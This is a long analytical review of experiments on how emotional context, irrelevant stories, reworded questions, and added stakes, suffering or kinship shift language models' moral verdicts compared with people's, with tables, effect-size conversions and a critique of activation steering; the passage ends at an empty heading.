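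Pleasant stories shifted Qwen's answers away from the middle option, "It's acceptable", in both directions. The share of "It's good" answers rose from 7.5% to 11.2%, and the share of "It's wrong" answers rose from 11.9% to 16.3%.

The Reddit results point the other way for two of the models. Shaw and colleagues emphasise that unpleasant stories increased the share of "Everyone Sucks Here" verdicts, and they did, by up to seven points. But in Llama and Qwen, the share of "You're the Asshole" fell by much more. Qwen cleared the narrator in 47% of cases without a story, 73% after a neutral story and 79% after an unpleasant one. That is a rise of 32 points, in the direction of more leniency towards the person telling the story. Most of it came from adding any text at all. (Llama's figures are less reliable, because more than a quarter of its probability fell on something other than the five verdicts.)

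So the same stories made Qwen harsher about one-line acts and more lenient about long posts. Part of the reason may be that the Norm Bank acts gave Qwen no particular person to blame, while in the Reddit posts it could blame the other party. That is a guess, and it doesn't explain why neutral stories had such a large effect. Shaw and colleagues also used a classifier to score the models' explanations for moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty, and found that the average scores changed by less than two points. The models reached different verdicts while appealing to much the same values.

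Shaw and colleagues compare the Norm Bank results with a 2011 study that linked opposition to gay marriage to disgust sensitivity, which is how strongly a person tends to react to disgusting things. That study concerns a difference between people, whereas the stories test how exposure affects one judge. The comparable human experiments are the ones Landy and Goodwin pooled, where the effect was close to zero.

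### Pictures, warnings and reasoning

The pictures had much smaller effects than the stories. The unpleasant ones showed things like garbage, and the researchers left out all images of people and animals to avoid graphic content. Of the two image-reading models tested, Gemma had the largest fall compared with no picture, 1.1 points in both clear and ambiguous cases. Qwen's image-reading version fell by 0.4 points in clear cases and rose by 1.5 in ambiguous ones. A photograph of garbage may be a weaker stimulus than a page-long story about a drunk man's sweat, so this comparison doesn't show that models are less sensitive to images than to text.

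The researchers also reran the clear cases with an added instruction to ignore morally irrelevant context. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, from no story to an unpleasant story.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Shaw and colleagues conclude that the biases are deeply embedded and hard to remove with instructions. That fits the results for Llama and Gemma, where the instruction made the bias slightly worse, but for Qwen one added instruction removed about 85% of the effect. Llama and Qwen may have responded differently because they had different problems. An instruction to ignore a story's mood can help a model that responds to the mood, but if the length of the text confuses the model, the instruction adds to that length.

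Reasoning before answering also helped, though the evidence is limited to one small model, Qwen, and a smaller set of 50 scenarios. Unpleasant stories lowered Qwen's figure from 95.5% to 88.0% when it answered at once, and from 99.4% to 98.2% when it reasoned first. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned the story, but it mostly chose the better action anyway.

Size had no consistent effect within the three families of small models. Gemma's 1-billion-parameter version lost 14 points after unpleasant stories, while the 4-billion version lost two. Llama's 1-billion version lost three points and its 3-billion version lost 30, but the smaller one started at only 65%, so it had much less room to fall. The smallest Gemma scored about 49% whatever came before the question, which means it was guessing.

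No human control group read the same stories before the same dilemmas. The researchers also always put a single story at the start, so nobody knows what happens when unpleasant material builds up over a long conversation. This is common, for example when someone describes a terrible week to a chatbot and then asks whether to lie to a friend. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's single irrelevant sentences are at the mild end of the range of irrelevant material, and they changed few verdicts beyond what repeating the question would. Shaw and colleagues' stories are somewhere in the middle.

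### Emotions inside the case

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, put the emotion in the case itself instead of in the judge's surroundings. They began with 4,678 one-line situations from r/AmItheAsshole about which people disagree, such as buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion from a list of twelve and wrote a version with each, so the puppy case begins "Feeling joy" in one version and "Feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models then rated each version's acceptability from 1 to 7.

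They ran a second test on 1,008 claims about what someone deserves. These come in groups of four that differ by a few words, two of them reasonable and two not. It is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, for example, but not because you cheated on him. For each group, the researchers calculated the gap between the average ratings,

$$G=\bar s_{\text{reasonable}}-\bar s_{\text{unreasonable}},$$

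and counted a flip when adding an emotion changed the sign of $G$. The table gives the average change in rating on the Reddit situations and the percentage of groups that flipped on the second test. The bottom row comes from a small study of human raters.

| Rater | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion | Flips, positive (%) | Flips, negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18 | 19 |
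| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3 | 4 |
| People | +0.20 | +0.25 | – | – |

A flip means that the average ratings of two pairs of claims changed places or became equal. This is weaker than Saim and Jiang's description of flips as reversals of up to 20% of binary moral judgments, since no model gave a yes-or-no verdict. By their formula, a change also counts as a flip when the model first had the order wrong and the emotion corrected it. They did not report how often the order changed when a model rated the same claims twice, so the rates of 3 or 4% may be only noise. The rates of 14 to 20% for the smaller models are harder to attribute to noise.

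They also report that the gap shrank, whether or not it reversed, in 18 to 58% of groups. Random variation in the ratings would shrink the gap in up to about half of the groups, so we can learn little from most of these figures.

Smaller models generally shifted more. This was true within the Llama family and, on most measures, within the Qwen family, and the two most capable models barely shifted on average. But in situations on which most people agree, positive emotions shifted the larger Qwen model more (+1.13) than the smaller one (+0.97). Emotions had about as large an effect in these situations as in contested ones, so the shifts are not confined to cases where a model is undecided.

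#### A prompt that points at the emotion

Saim and Jiang's prompt probably inflated the differences. They showed each model the original and both emotional versions together. They told it to rate each version independently, but also to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", and to write a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. This comes close to telling the model that the emotion should make a difference, and people given the same instructions would probably change their ratings too.

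The smaller models may therefore shift more because they follow such hints more readily, not because they are more sensitive to emotion. A cleaner test would show a model one version per conversation, as Chandramouli and Gernand did with their gain and loss stories.

The emotions are also probably relevant. One of the four sentence patterns was "Out of [emotion]", which gives the person's motive. Many people, and the criminal law in many countries, treat harm done out of compassion differently from harm done out of anger. Saim and Jiang left the emotions unexplained so that they would signal only feeling, but a motive is part of what the person did.

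The effects of individual emotions suggest that the models took the emotions as information about the narrator. Compassion raised the ratings most, and anger and disgust lowered them. Relief tended to lower them, perhaps because people feel relief after getting away with something. Remorse raised them, although it is a negative emotion. When the researchers left out relief and remorse, Qwen3-30B's average change with negative emotions went from +0.15 to −0.38, so remorse alone explains why negative emotions had raised that model's ratings on average.

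#### Four human raters

The claim that people show no such systematic shift rests on four people. Each rated all three versions of the same 100 situations, for 1,200 ratings in total. On average, they gave 3.82 to the originals, 4.02 to the versions with a positive emotion and 4.07 to those with a negative one.

| Rater | Original | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
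|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 3.55 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 4.07 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 3.87 | +0.08 | +0.85 |

Only the first rater followed the same pattern as most of the models. The fourth rater's ratings rose by 0.85 when the narrator expressed a negative emotion, which is more than most of the models shifted in either direction. The raters did respond to the emotions, but in different ways that partly cancelled in the average. With only four raters, that average could easily have come out differently.

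Saim and Jiang call the difference between people and models an alignment gap. That seems fair for the smaller models, since no rater's scores shifted by a full point in both directions, as Qwen3-8B's did. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, there is too little evidence. GPT-5.1's changes of +0.12 and −0.24 are close to the first rater's +0.31 and −0.26, though smaller. The researchers don't report whether the raters saw the three versions side by side or were told to think about how the emotions changed the rating. If the raters weren't told this, the models had a hint that the raters lacked.

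All four human raters and most of the models found an act more acceptable when the narrator regretted it. This does not seem to be a bias, because someone who regrets an act has already accepted part of the criticism. The raters disagreed about anger. Its effect ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.6, perhaps because a reader can take anger either as a bad motive or as a sign that somebody provoked the narrator.

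## Changes with moral weight: stakes, suffering and family ties

Most of the experiments described so far changed something that arguably shouldn't matter and counted each changed verdict against the judge. A judge who answered "no" to every question without reading it would get a perfect score. To find out whether a judge responds to the right things, experimenters also have to change something that many people think should matter. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this by spelling out the stakes, describing the suffering or introducing family ties.

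### Adding reasons to break a rule

The researchers began with the ambiguous half of MoralChoice and kept dilemmas in which exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill". GPT-4o then wrote up to three variants of each, which the researchers checked by hand. The final set has 302 dilemmas. In one, a gang holds hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

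| Variant | What it does | Hostage dilemma | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | spells out the benefits of breaking the rule | the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 |
| Suffering | describes the distress that breaking the rule would relieve | a recording carries screams and pleas for help | 138 |
| Kinship | replaces a stranger with someone close | the hostages are your family | 178 |

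GPT-4o had instructions to change only the emphasis and keep the actions, number of people and main outcomes the same. It didn't fully follow them, because its stakes version mentions further crimes that are not in the original dilemma. Someone who changes their verdict after reading that version may be responding to a new benefit.

Sauter and Schirmer gave the dilemmas to 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Scherrer and colleagues' six question forms and 60 answers per version. They measured the shift as

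$$\text{shift}=\hat p(\text{break the rule}\mid\text{variant})-\hat p(\text{break the rule}\mid\text{original}).$$

On the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. Nearly all of them moved towards breaking it when the researchers added a variant, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The table gives average shifts in percentage points. The model rows cover the 108 dilemmas that have all three variants, and the first row averages the open and closed models, weighted by the number of each. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

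| Group | Stakes | Suffering | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 models | 10.5 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| 15 open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 closed models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Models under 10 billion parameters | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Models over 100 billion parameters | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| People (20 dilemmas) | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

Small models responded to the stakes about as much as large ones did, but much less to kinship. The "over 100 billion" row contains only two models, both from DeepSeek, so it is weak evidence about size in general. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed the shifts by at most 1.5 points, except that Qwen3-8B's response to the stakes fell from 17.5 to 11.6.

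Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average on the variants against its average on the originals, and the fitted lines were close to parallel with the line of no change. A model that rarely breaks rules therefore shifted by about as much as one that often does. With 22 models the slopes are imprecise, but a strict baseline offers little protection against this kind of pressure.

#### Is it the content or just the extra text?

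Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control condition with irrelevant additions. The models' average willingness to break rules started below 50%, so if extra text confuses a model into guessing, its average rises towards 50% and the model appears more willing to break rules.

Confusion can't explain most of the result, though. The closed models broke the rule in 31% of answers to the original dilemmas, so they would have to guess on nearly half of the dilemmas to produce a 9-point rise. Meta's Llama models started at 46.5%. Guessing on every dilemma would raise that by only 3.5 points, to 50%, but the stakes variants raised it by 8.4.

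GPT-4.1 provides a rough control. The unpleasant stories that Shaw and colleagues used barely changed its answers to ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas, whereas added stakes and suffering often reversed verdicts it had been firm about. The experiments used different protocols, but together they suggest that GPT-4.1 responds to the content of an addition.

Every variant favours breaking the rule, which is a remaining weakness. No variant makes the gang's leader a brother of the person deciding, or describes the agony of the person who would be killed. Sauter and Schirmer cite earlier work in which vivid descriptions of direct harm made people stick to rules more. Without variants that favour keeping the rule, the experiment can't distinguish a model that weighs stakes and family ties from one that treats any added reason as permission to break it.

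### People respond most to family, models to stakes

For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, seeing one version of each. On the originals they chose to break the rule 57% of the time, more often than most of the models. The share rose to 65% with explicit stakes, 67% with vivid suffering and 69% when someone close was involved.

Sauter and Schirmer report Cohen's d values of 0.69 to 0.78 for these shifts, but the standard conversion from choice shares gives about 0.2 to 0.3. Their values are higher because they divided the average shift by the spread of shifts between dilemmas, and that spread is small.

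People's order in the table is the reverse of the models' order, but neither ranking is precise. The 95% confidence intervals for people run from 4 to 13 points for stakes, 4 to 18 for suffering and 5 to 19 for kinship, so the human ranking could easily be due to chance. The survey also covered only four moral rules, while the model averages come from a wider set of dilemmas. Not every model followed the general order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and kinship than to stakes.

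If the contrast is real, the instructions may explain part of it. Sauter and Schirmer told people to go with their gut feeling, and they point to the theory that feelings and relationships drive quick judgments, while weighing consequences takes slower thought. A simpler possibility is that people who read "your family" think of particular people, which a model can't do because it has no family.

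How models compared with people depended on the dilemma. In one about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people shifted moderately when the text spelled out the harm, but some models went from always keeping the rule to always breaking it. In a dilemma about assisted death, a vivid description of the dying patient's agony shifted people's judgments but not those of most models. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three variants shifted people's judgments a lot but barely changed the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training and training to follow instructions keep the models' judgments from changing in such cases, but they didn't test this.

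*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) also offers weak evidence that people and models treat kinship differently. In an earlier survey, Iranian students imagined directing a hospital where their own son was severely ill with COVID-19. 47% said they would transfer him to a better-equipped hospital even if this would infect nurses and kill them. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both said they would not, as did the majority of the students. Each model apparently answered only once, and a single answer can't show whether a model gives the son any weight.

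### Agreeing on verdicts, disagreeing on shifts

Sauter and Schirmer found that models that match people's verdicts on the original dilemmas don't necessarily shift with them when the dilemmas change. They classed the verdicts on each dilemma as "break the rule", "ambiguous" or "keep the rule", and counted how often a model's class matched people's. For each variant, they also correlated the model's shifts with the human shifts across the 20 dilemmas. GPT-5.1 had the same class as people in 45% of dilemmas, but its shifts were almost unrelated to theirs, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.11. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed in only 35% of dilemmas, yet its correlations were 0.52 for stakes and 0.61 for suffering.

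This is possible because a verdict and a change of verdict are different quantities. Suppose that half of people would break the rule in each of two dilemmas, and that adding a family tie raises the share to 70% in the first but leaves it unchanged in the second. A model that starts at 50% in both but shifts only in the second agrees with people before the tie is added and disagrees afterward. A model that starts at 10% in both and rises to 30% only in the first disagrees with people throughout, but the tie shifts its verdicts by the same 20 points. A model can therefore match people's ordinary verdicts, which most benchmarks reward, without learning why people hold them.

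Models that agree with people at the start also tend to shift more like them, with many exceptions. Across the 22 models, the agreement rate has a correlation of about 0.6 with the average of each model's three correlations. GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement, 65%, and the second-highest average correlation. Sauter and Schirmer therefore overstate the separation when they call the two kinds of agreement "largely detached".

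The human data are also too noisy to support many conclusions about any one model. About 33 people answered each version of each dilemma, so the measured human shift in a single dilemma has a standard error of roughly 12 points, as large as the average shift. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, and only six of the 66 correlations did.

### Turning the sensitivity up and down

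Sauter and Schirmer then tried to control the shifts in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by editing its activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes a text. This technique is called activation steering. For each dilemma $x_i$ and its variant $v(x_i)$, they recorded the activations $h$ at the end of the prompt and subtracted one from the other, which leaves a rough trace of what the variant added. They averaged these differences into a single direction,

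$$s=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,[h(v(x_i))-h(x_i)]}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\max(0,\text{shift}_i),$$

so that dilemmas where the variant had pushed the model further towards breaking the rule counted for more. While the model read a new dilemma, they added $\alpha s$ to its activations and rescaled the result to its original length. A negative $\alpha$ should mute the effect of the variant and a positive one should amplify it.

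Steering worked as intended on 32 held-out dilemmas. With each unit of $\alpha$, the share of rule-breaking answers to the variants rose by 2.2 points for stakes, 2.6 for suffering and 1.7 for kinship. Written instructions had less effect than steering at full strength, except that an instruction to stick to ethical rules reduced the effect of stakes more than steering did.

However, steering may not have changed the model's sensitivity. Sauter and Schirmer also steered the original dilemmas, which contain no added stakes, suffering or relatives, and rule-breaking answers rose by almost the same amounts (2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points per unit). The table uses their fitted lines to compare steering only the variant, as in their main test, with steering both the variant and the original, as would happen if a company left steering on.

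| Gap between variant and original, in points | $\alpha=-5$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=+5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes, steering the variant only | −2 | 9 | 20 |
| Stakes, steering both | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Suffering, steering the variant only | −11 | 2 | 15 |
| Suffering, steering both | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kinship, steering the variant only | −3 | 6 | 14 |
| Kinship, steering both | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Steering the model on dilemmas about both family and strangers makes it stricter or laxer overall but hardly changes the gap between how it treats the two. Sauter and Schirmer imagine a legal assistant with muted sensitivity that keeps to the rules. By these figures, steering would make that assistant stricter with everyone but about as partial as before. Steering the model only when it detects a family tie might avoid this, but they didn't test that on mixed cases.

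Steering at full strength also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by one to three points on average. The drop was much larger on the commonsense morality part of the ethics test, where the model's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% when the researchers steered it to respond less to suffering.

### Missing a change of meaning

Sauter and Schirmer's models reacted to about ten added words. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also react when changing a word or two reverses the meaning of a sentence. They reworded 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts from earlier research, in one case by changing a single letter. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original sentences or the reworded ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated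 both sets, ten times each: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on psychology experiments.

| Act | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
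| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes | −2.24 | −1.27 | −3.80 | −2.37 |

GPT-4o-mini rated the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners as almost perfectly ethical. It could detect some changes, and its ratings moved more than people's did when exam answers became notes. Its rating of rat traps may also reflect a moral disagreement rather than a misreading, but no moral outlook explains its rating of −3.82 for shaving somebody.

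The next table summarises all 30 sentences. The last column is the average size of the change in rating, in either direction.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own ratings, original and reworded | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
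| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

All four models' ratings of the original sentences match people's almost perfectly. Their ratings of the reworded sentences are closer to people's ratings of the originals (correlations of 0.82 to 0.98) than to people's ratings of the reworded versions. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning.

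The evidence that the two larger open models differ from people is weaker. After correction for multiple tests, the correlation between their original and reworded ratings is not significantly higher than people's, although a separate regression test found that their ratings changed differently from people's. Centaur, a Llama model further trained on psychology experiments, scored about the same as the Llama model it came from.

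The rewordings also exaggerate the gap somewhat. Several describe bizarre situations, such as a man blocking his wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens. People's ratings of that one averaged −0.06 and varied very widely, so the change in their average partly reflects confusion about the sentence. The models are also old, and none reasoned at length before answering. A recent reasoning model might well take the word "rightfully" into account.

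Small models may respond more to the amount of text favouring an action than to its meaning, which could explain both these results and Sauter and Schirmer's. The stakes and suffering variants added 10 to 12 words to a 36-word dilemma, while the kinship variants usually replaced only a word or two and changed small models' judgments least. Describing the family tie in as many words as the suffering could test this explanation.

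### When is a shift a bias?

A shift in judgment is a framing effect only if nothing relevant to the right answer has changed. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports that changing only a person's gender or pronoun shifts models' judgments of fairness, a shift few people would defend. Whether a shift caused by a family tie is a bias depends on the moral question the dilemma poses.

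Many people believe that parents owe their children more than they owe strangers, and so find it more acceptable for a parent to smuggle in illegal medicine for a sick child than for a stranger to do so. Under an impartial theory such as utilitarianism, kinship makes no difference in itself, though it can matter indirectly if families work better when their members favour each other. The role of the person deciding matters too. A hospital director has promised to treat patients alike, so having a son among them could be a reason to leave the decision to somebody else. It is therefore consistent to give kinship weight at home and none in the hospital.

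The options in these dilemmas, "I kill the leader" and "I refuse to kill the leader", describe what someone would do, and a person might kill to save their family and still think it wrong. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares what models call right, what they predict people would do and what they would decide themselves. Care for others weighed more in the models' reasons for what is right and for their own decisions than in their predictions about people. The size of a kinship shift could therefore depend on which of these questions a model takes itself to be answering.

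Adding the hostages' recorded screams to a kidnapping case adds no information for anyone who imagines the case properly, because they already know the hostages are terrified. If readers change their verdict anyway, at least one of the verdicts gave the suffering the wrong weight, but the experiment can't show which. The plain version may have let readers neglect the suffering, or the vivid version may have led them to give too little weight to the life of the gang's leader. Saim and Jiang attached the emotion to the person acting, where it can reveal a motive. Here it belongs to the people who need help, and it reveals how badly they need it only if the original case left that in doubt.

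When researchers name an effect, they settle such questions, often without saying so. People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they needn't do the harm in person, as in Switch compared with Push. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) call this a "moral framing effect" in *A moral Turing test*, but anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect would say these are two different acts. The comparison also uses different stories for the two kinds of case, so it changes much more than the wording. The effect was larger in the two GPT-3.5 models they tested (d = 2.23 and 12.11) than in people (0.69), but a d of 12 mostly means the model's answers hardly varied.

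Even details that researchers add as noise can carry moral information. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can pick out the morally relevant features of a story amid irrelevant ones. In one story, a nurse wants to hire an agency to replace her family's ritual of sharing the care of older relatives. The details meant to be irrelevant include a ticking clock, a spoon tapping a glass and a soft sigh from her mother. But the sigh might bear on what she should do if it means that her mother is hurt.

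An experimenter can look for inconsistency without first deciding which features are relevant, by checking a judge's verdicts against its own account of what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) asks models to list up to five features that someone in a story should consider, and to divide 100 points among them by importance. An experimenter could ask for those weights and then run the kinship variant. If a model gives the family tie no points but its judgment still shifts by 10, it is inconsistent on any moral theory. If it gives the tie 30 points, the same shift may be consistent with its stated weights. The method also works for people, although they may not know what influences their judgments.

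Sauter and Schirmer see three options for developers: a model that declines to answer moral dilemmas, one that applies rules regardless of circumstances, and one that weighs circumstances as people do. They reject the first because users can get around refusals, and worry that the second would ignore the difference between a routine act and an emergency. The third requires developers to decide which people the model should resemble. Sauter and Schirmer couldn't settle that from their sample, which was 86% European and 71% under 35, and they warn that a model that copied people would also copy their favouritism towards their own group. A closer match to the human shifts is therefore not necessarily an improvement, and a model that responds less to kinship than people do may judge more fairly.

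## The effect sizes side by side

Results from people and from models can share a scale if both convert to Cohen's d. For a choice between two answers, the conversion starts from the odds. In the original disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme under one wording and 22% under the other. The odds are 2.57 and 0.28, and the odds ratio is 9.1, so

$$d=\ln(9.1)\times\frac{\sqrt3}{\pi}\approx2.21\times0.55\approx1.2.$$

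The conversion also works in reverse. If the two shares lie equally far above and below 50%, the higher one is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\pi d/(2\sqrt3)}}.$$

The pooled d of 0.50 in McDonald and colleagues' collection then corresponds to 61% against 39%, a gap of 22 points in the average published experiment. Their corrected d of 0.22 corresponds to 55% against 45%, a gap of 10 points. The 1981 gap was 50 points.

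When response rates are near 0% or 100%, as models' rates often are, even a tiny difference converts to a large d. GPT-4.1's one-point shift towards the worse action after reading Shaw and colleagues' unpleasant stories gives a d of about 1.1, nearly as large as the 1981 effect.

When a model always gives the same answer, d also depends on how many answers the experimenter collects. GPT-4.1 chose the certain option in all 120 of its answers to Chandramouli and Gernand's gain wordings, and in 38% of its answers to the loss wordings. With the usual 0.5 added to each count, d is 3.3. With ten times as many answers in the same proportions, d would be 4.6.

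The table therefore gives percentage points where possible, with d in brackets.

| What changes | People | Models | Same items? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lives lost | 50 points in 1981 (1.2); pooled (0.50); corrected (0.22) | 27 to 79 points (1.4 to 3.3) | Partly | Chandramouli and Gernand: six, including GPT-4.1 |
| Which case comes first | Switch (0.62), Drop (0.31), Push (0.18) | no test | – | – |
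| Order or labels of options | 5 points on ballots (0.12) | 10 to 78% of answers flip | No | Oh and Demberg: four open models |
| Yes-or-no question reversed | 4.6 points (0.10) | 9.8 to 33.7 points (0.22 to 0.77) | Yes | Cheung and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 |
| Altruism means not acting, rather than acting | about 0 points | about 49 points (2.7) | Yes | the same four |
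| Dispute retold | no test | 24% of verdicts flip | No | van Nuenen and Sachdeva: four, including GPT-4.1 |
| Something unpleasant beforehand | disgust (0.11); corrected (−0.01) | 1 to 13 points, compared with a neutral story | No | Shaw and colleagues: GPT-4.1 and three small models |
| Emotion added to the case | positive +0.20, negative +0.25, on a 7-point scale | positive −0.12 to +1.21, negative −1.15 to +0.15 | Yes, for 100 situations | Saim and Jiang: seven, including GPT-5.1 |
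| Stakes, suffering, kinship | 8.3, 10.5 and 12.2 points (0.19, 0.25, 0.29) | 10.5, 6.4 and 5.3 points | Partly | Sauter and Schirmer: 22, including GPT-5.1 |
| A word or two that changes the act | 2.20 on a 9-point scale | 0.42 to 1.25 | Yes | Schröder and colleagues: four, including GPT-4o-mini |

For the reversed question, the d values assume that answers centre on 50%. They would be larger for the same gaps anywhere else.

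### Why the rows can't be ranked

Retelling a dispute flipped 24% of the models' verdicts, and the average published experiment on lives saved and lives lost found a 22-point gap in people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a gap of 61% against 39% between two groups is compatible with any flip rate from 22% to 100%. Experiments that show both wordings to the same people could show how often people change their answers, but their results vary even more than those from separate groups. The estimated variance of their true effects is 0.22. If those effects follow a bell curve around the pooled estimate of 0.67, about 95% lie between −0.25 and 1.6.

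Cohen's d also divides by a spread that means something different for each kind of subject. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* has a model of forced choices that makes the problem easy to see. Let $\theta$ be a language model's stance on a dilemma, estimated separately from ratings. A wording pushes the stance up or down by $m$, and $s$ measures how gradually the verdict changes as the stance moves from one side to the other:

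$$p_{\pm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}.$$

The logarithm of the odds ratio between the two wordings is then $2m/s$, so

$$d=\frac{2\sqrt3}{\pi}\cdot\frac{m}{s}\approx1.1\,\frac{m}{s}.$$

In that study, $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across models, even though all of them ran at temperature 1. The same shift of $m=0.1$ would give a d of 3.7 at the low end of this range and 0.12 at the high end. A model can therefore have a large d even if the wording barely changes its answers, because it gives nearly the same answer every time.

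Sauter and Schirmer tried to make the human and model results parallel by treating their 132 participants as one "survey respondent", whose probability of breaking a rule is the share of people who chose to. They count a flip when this probability crosses 50%. The numbers then have the same form, but a human flip is a change of majority, and how many individuals would have changed their minds can't be determined from the study.

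#### Which results get into the comparison

Publication bias inflates the human figures, as the corrected values in the table show. Nobody seems to have pooled and corrected the experiments on models in the same way, and experimenters have even more freedom with models, because trying another prompt takes almost no effort.

The choice of items alone can more than double an effect. The first eight models Lee and colleagues tested answered "no" to both versions in 30% of the contested scenarios the researchers kept, but in 12% of a random sample of those they discarded.

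Whether models as a group respond more than people also depends on how many small models the experimenter includes. Averaged over Saim and Jiang's seven models, a positive emotion raised ratings by 0.58 points, almost three times the human figure of 0.20. Averaged over GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash alone, the effect was zero, because one model's ratings rose by 0.12 and the other's fell by 0.12.

Giving people and models identical text makes the comparison direct, but it keeps any preference for an option's position or label. Barabadi and colleagues did this by pasting the original questions, options and rating scales into the public chat interfaces, and they asked again when a model declined to choose. Averaging over question forms, as Sauter and Schirmer did for their models, removes much of that preference, but then the models answer a different questionnaire from the people. Experimenters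 could avoid this trade-off by varying the forms for people as well.

### Where both judged the same items

#### Reversing the question

Models moved more than people here. In the everyday dilemmas, their gaps were about two to seven times as large as people's.

The contrast is even larger in the collective action problems, where only the models' answers depended on whether the altruistic choice was to act or to do nothing. These are the best matched results in the table, because the samples were large and two of the three human studies were preregistered. But the models date from 2024, and the percentages come from 404 Media's report, not the paper's abstract.

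#### Adding an emotion

The small models' judgments shifted more than people's, while the capable models' shifts did not clearly differ from people's. If the four raters are treated as a sample of people in general, a 95% interval for the human shift runs from about −0.2 to +0.6 with a positive emotion and from −0.5 to +1.0 with a negative one. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B fall inside both ranges. Qwen3-8B falls well outside both, while Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B clearly exceed only the range for positive emotions.

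Negative emotions lowered most models' ratings and raised those of most human raters, but the intervals are so wide that a few more raters could change this contrast.

Saim and Jiang published the standard deviations of the models' shifts across situations, so the average shifts can be converted to the kind of d that within-subjects studies use. Dividing each average by its standard deviation gives 1.2 for Qwen3-8B with a positive emotion and 0.15 for GPT-5.1. The human raters' shifts can't be converted because their standard deviations are missing, so raw rating points are better for comparing the models with people.

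#### Stakes, suffering and kinship

Models moved about as much as people overall, but slightly more in response to the stakes and less in response to suffering and kinship.

Converting to d doesn't change this pattern. The closed models' baseline willingness to break the rule was about 31%, so their shifts correspond to d values of 0.22 for stakes (0.19 for people), 0.19 for suffering (0.25 for people) and 0.15 for kinship (0.29 for people). All of these are small effects by the usual standards.

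All three 22-model averages also lie within the 95% intervals for people, though the kinship average is right at the edge of its interval. The evidence is too weak to show that people care more about family than models do, and it does not support the idea that models are more sensitive overall.

Sauter and Schirmer report that sensitivity rose in newer open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek, but fell in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

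#### Changing what the act is

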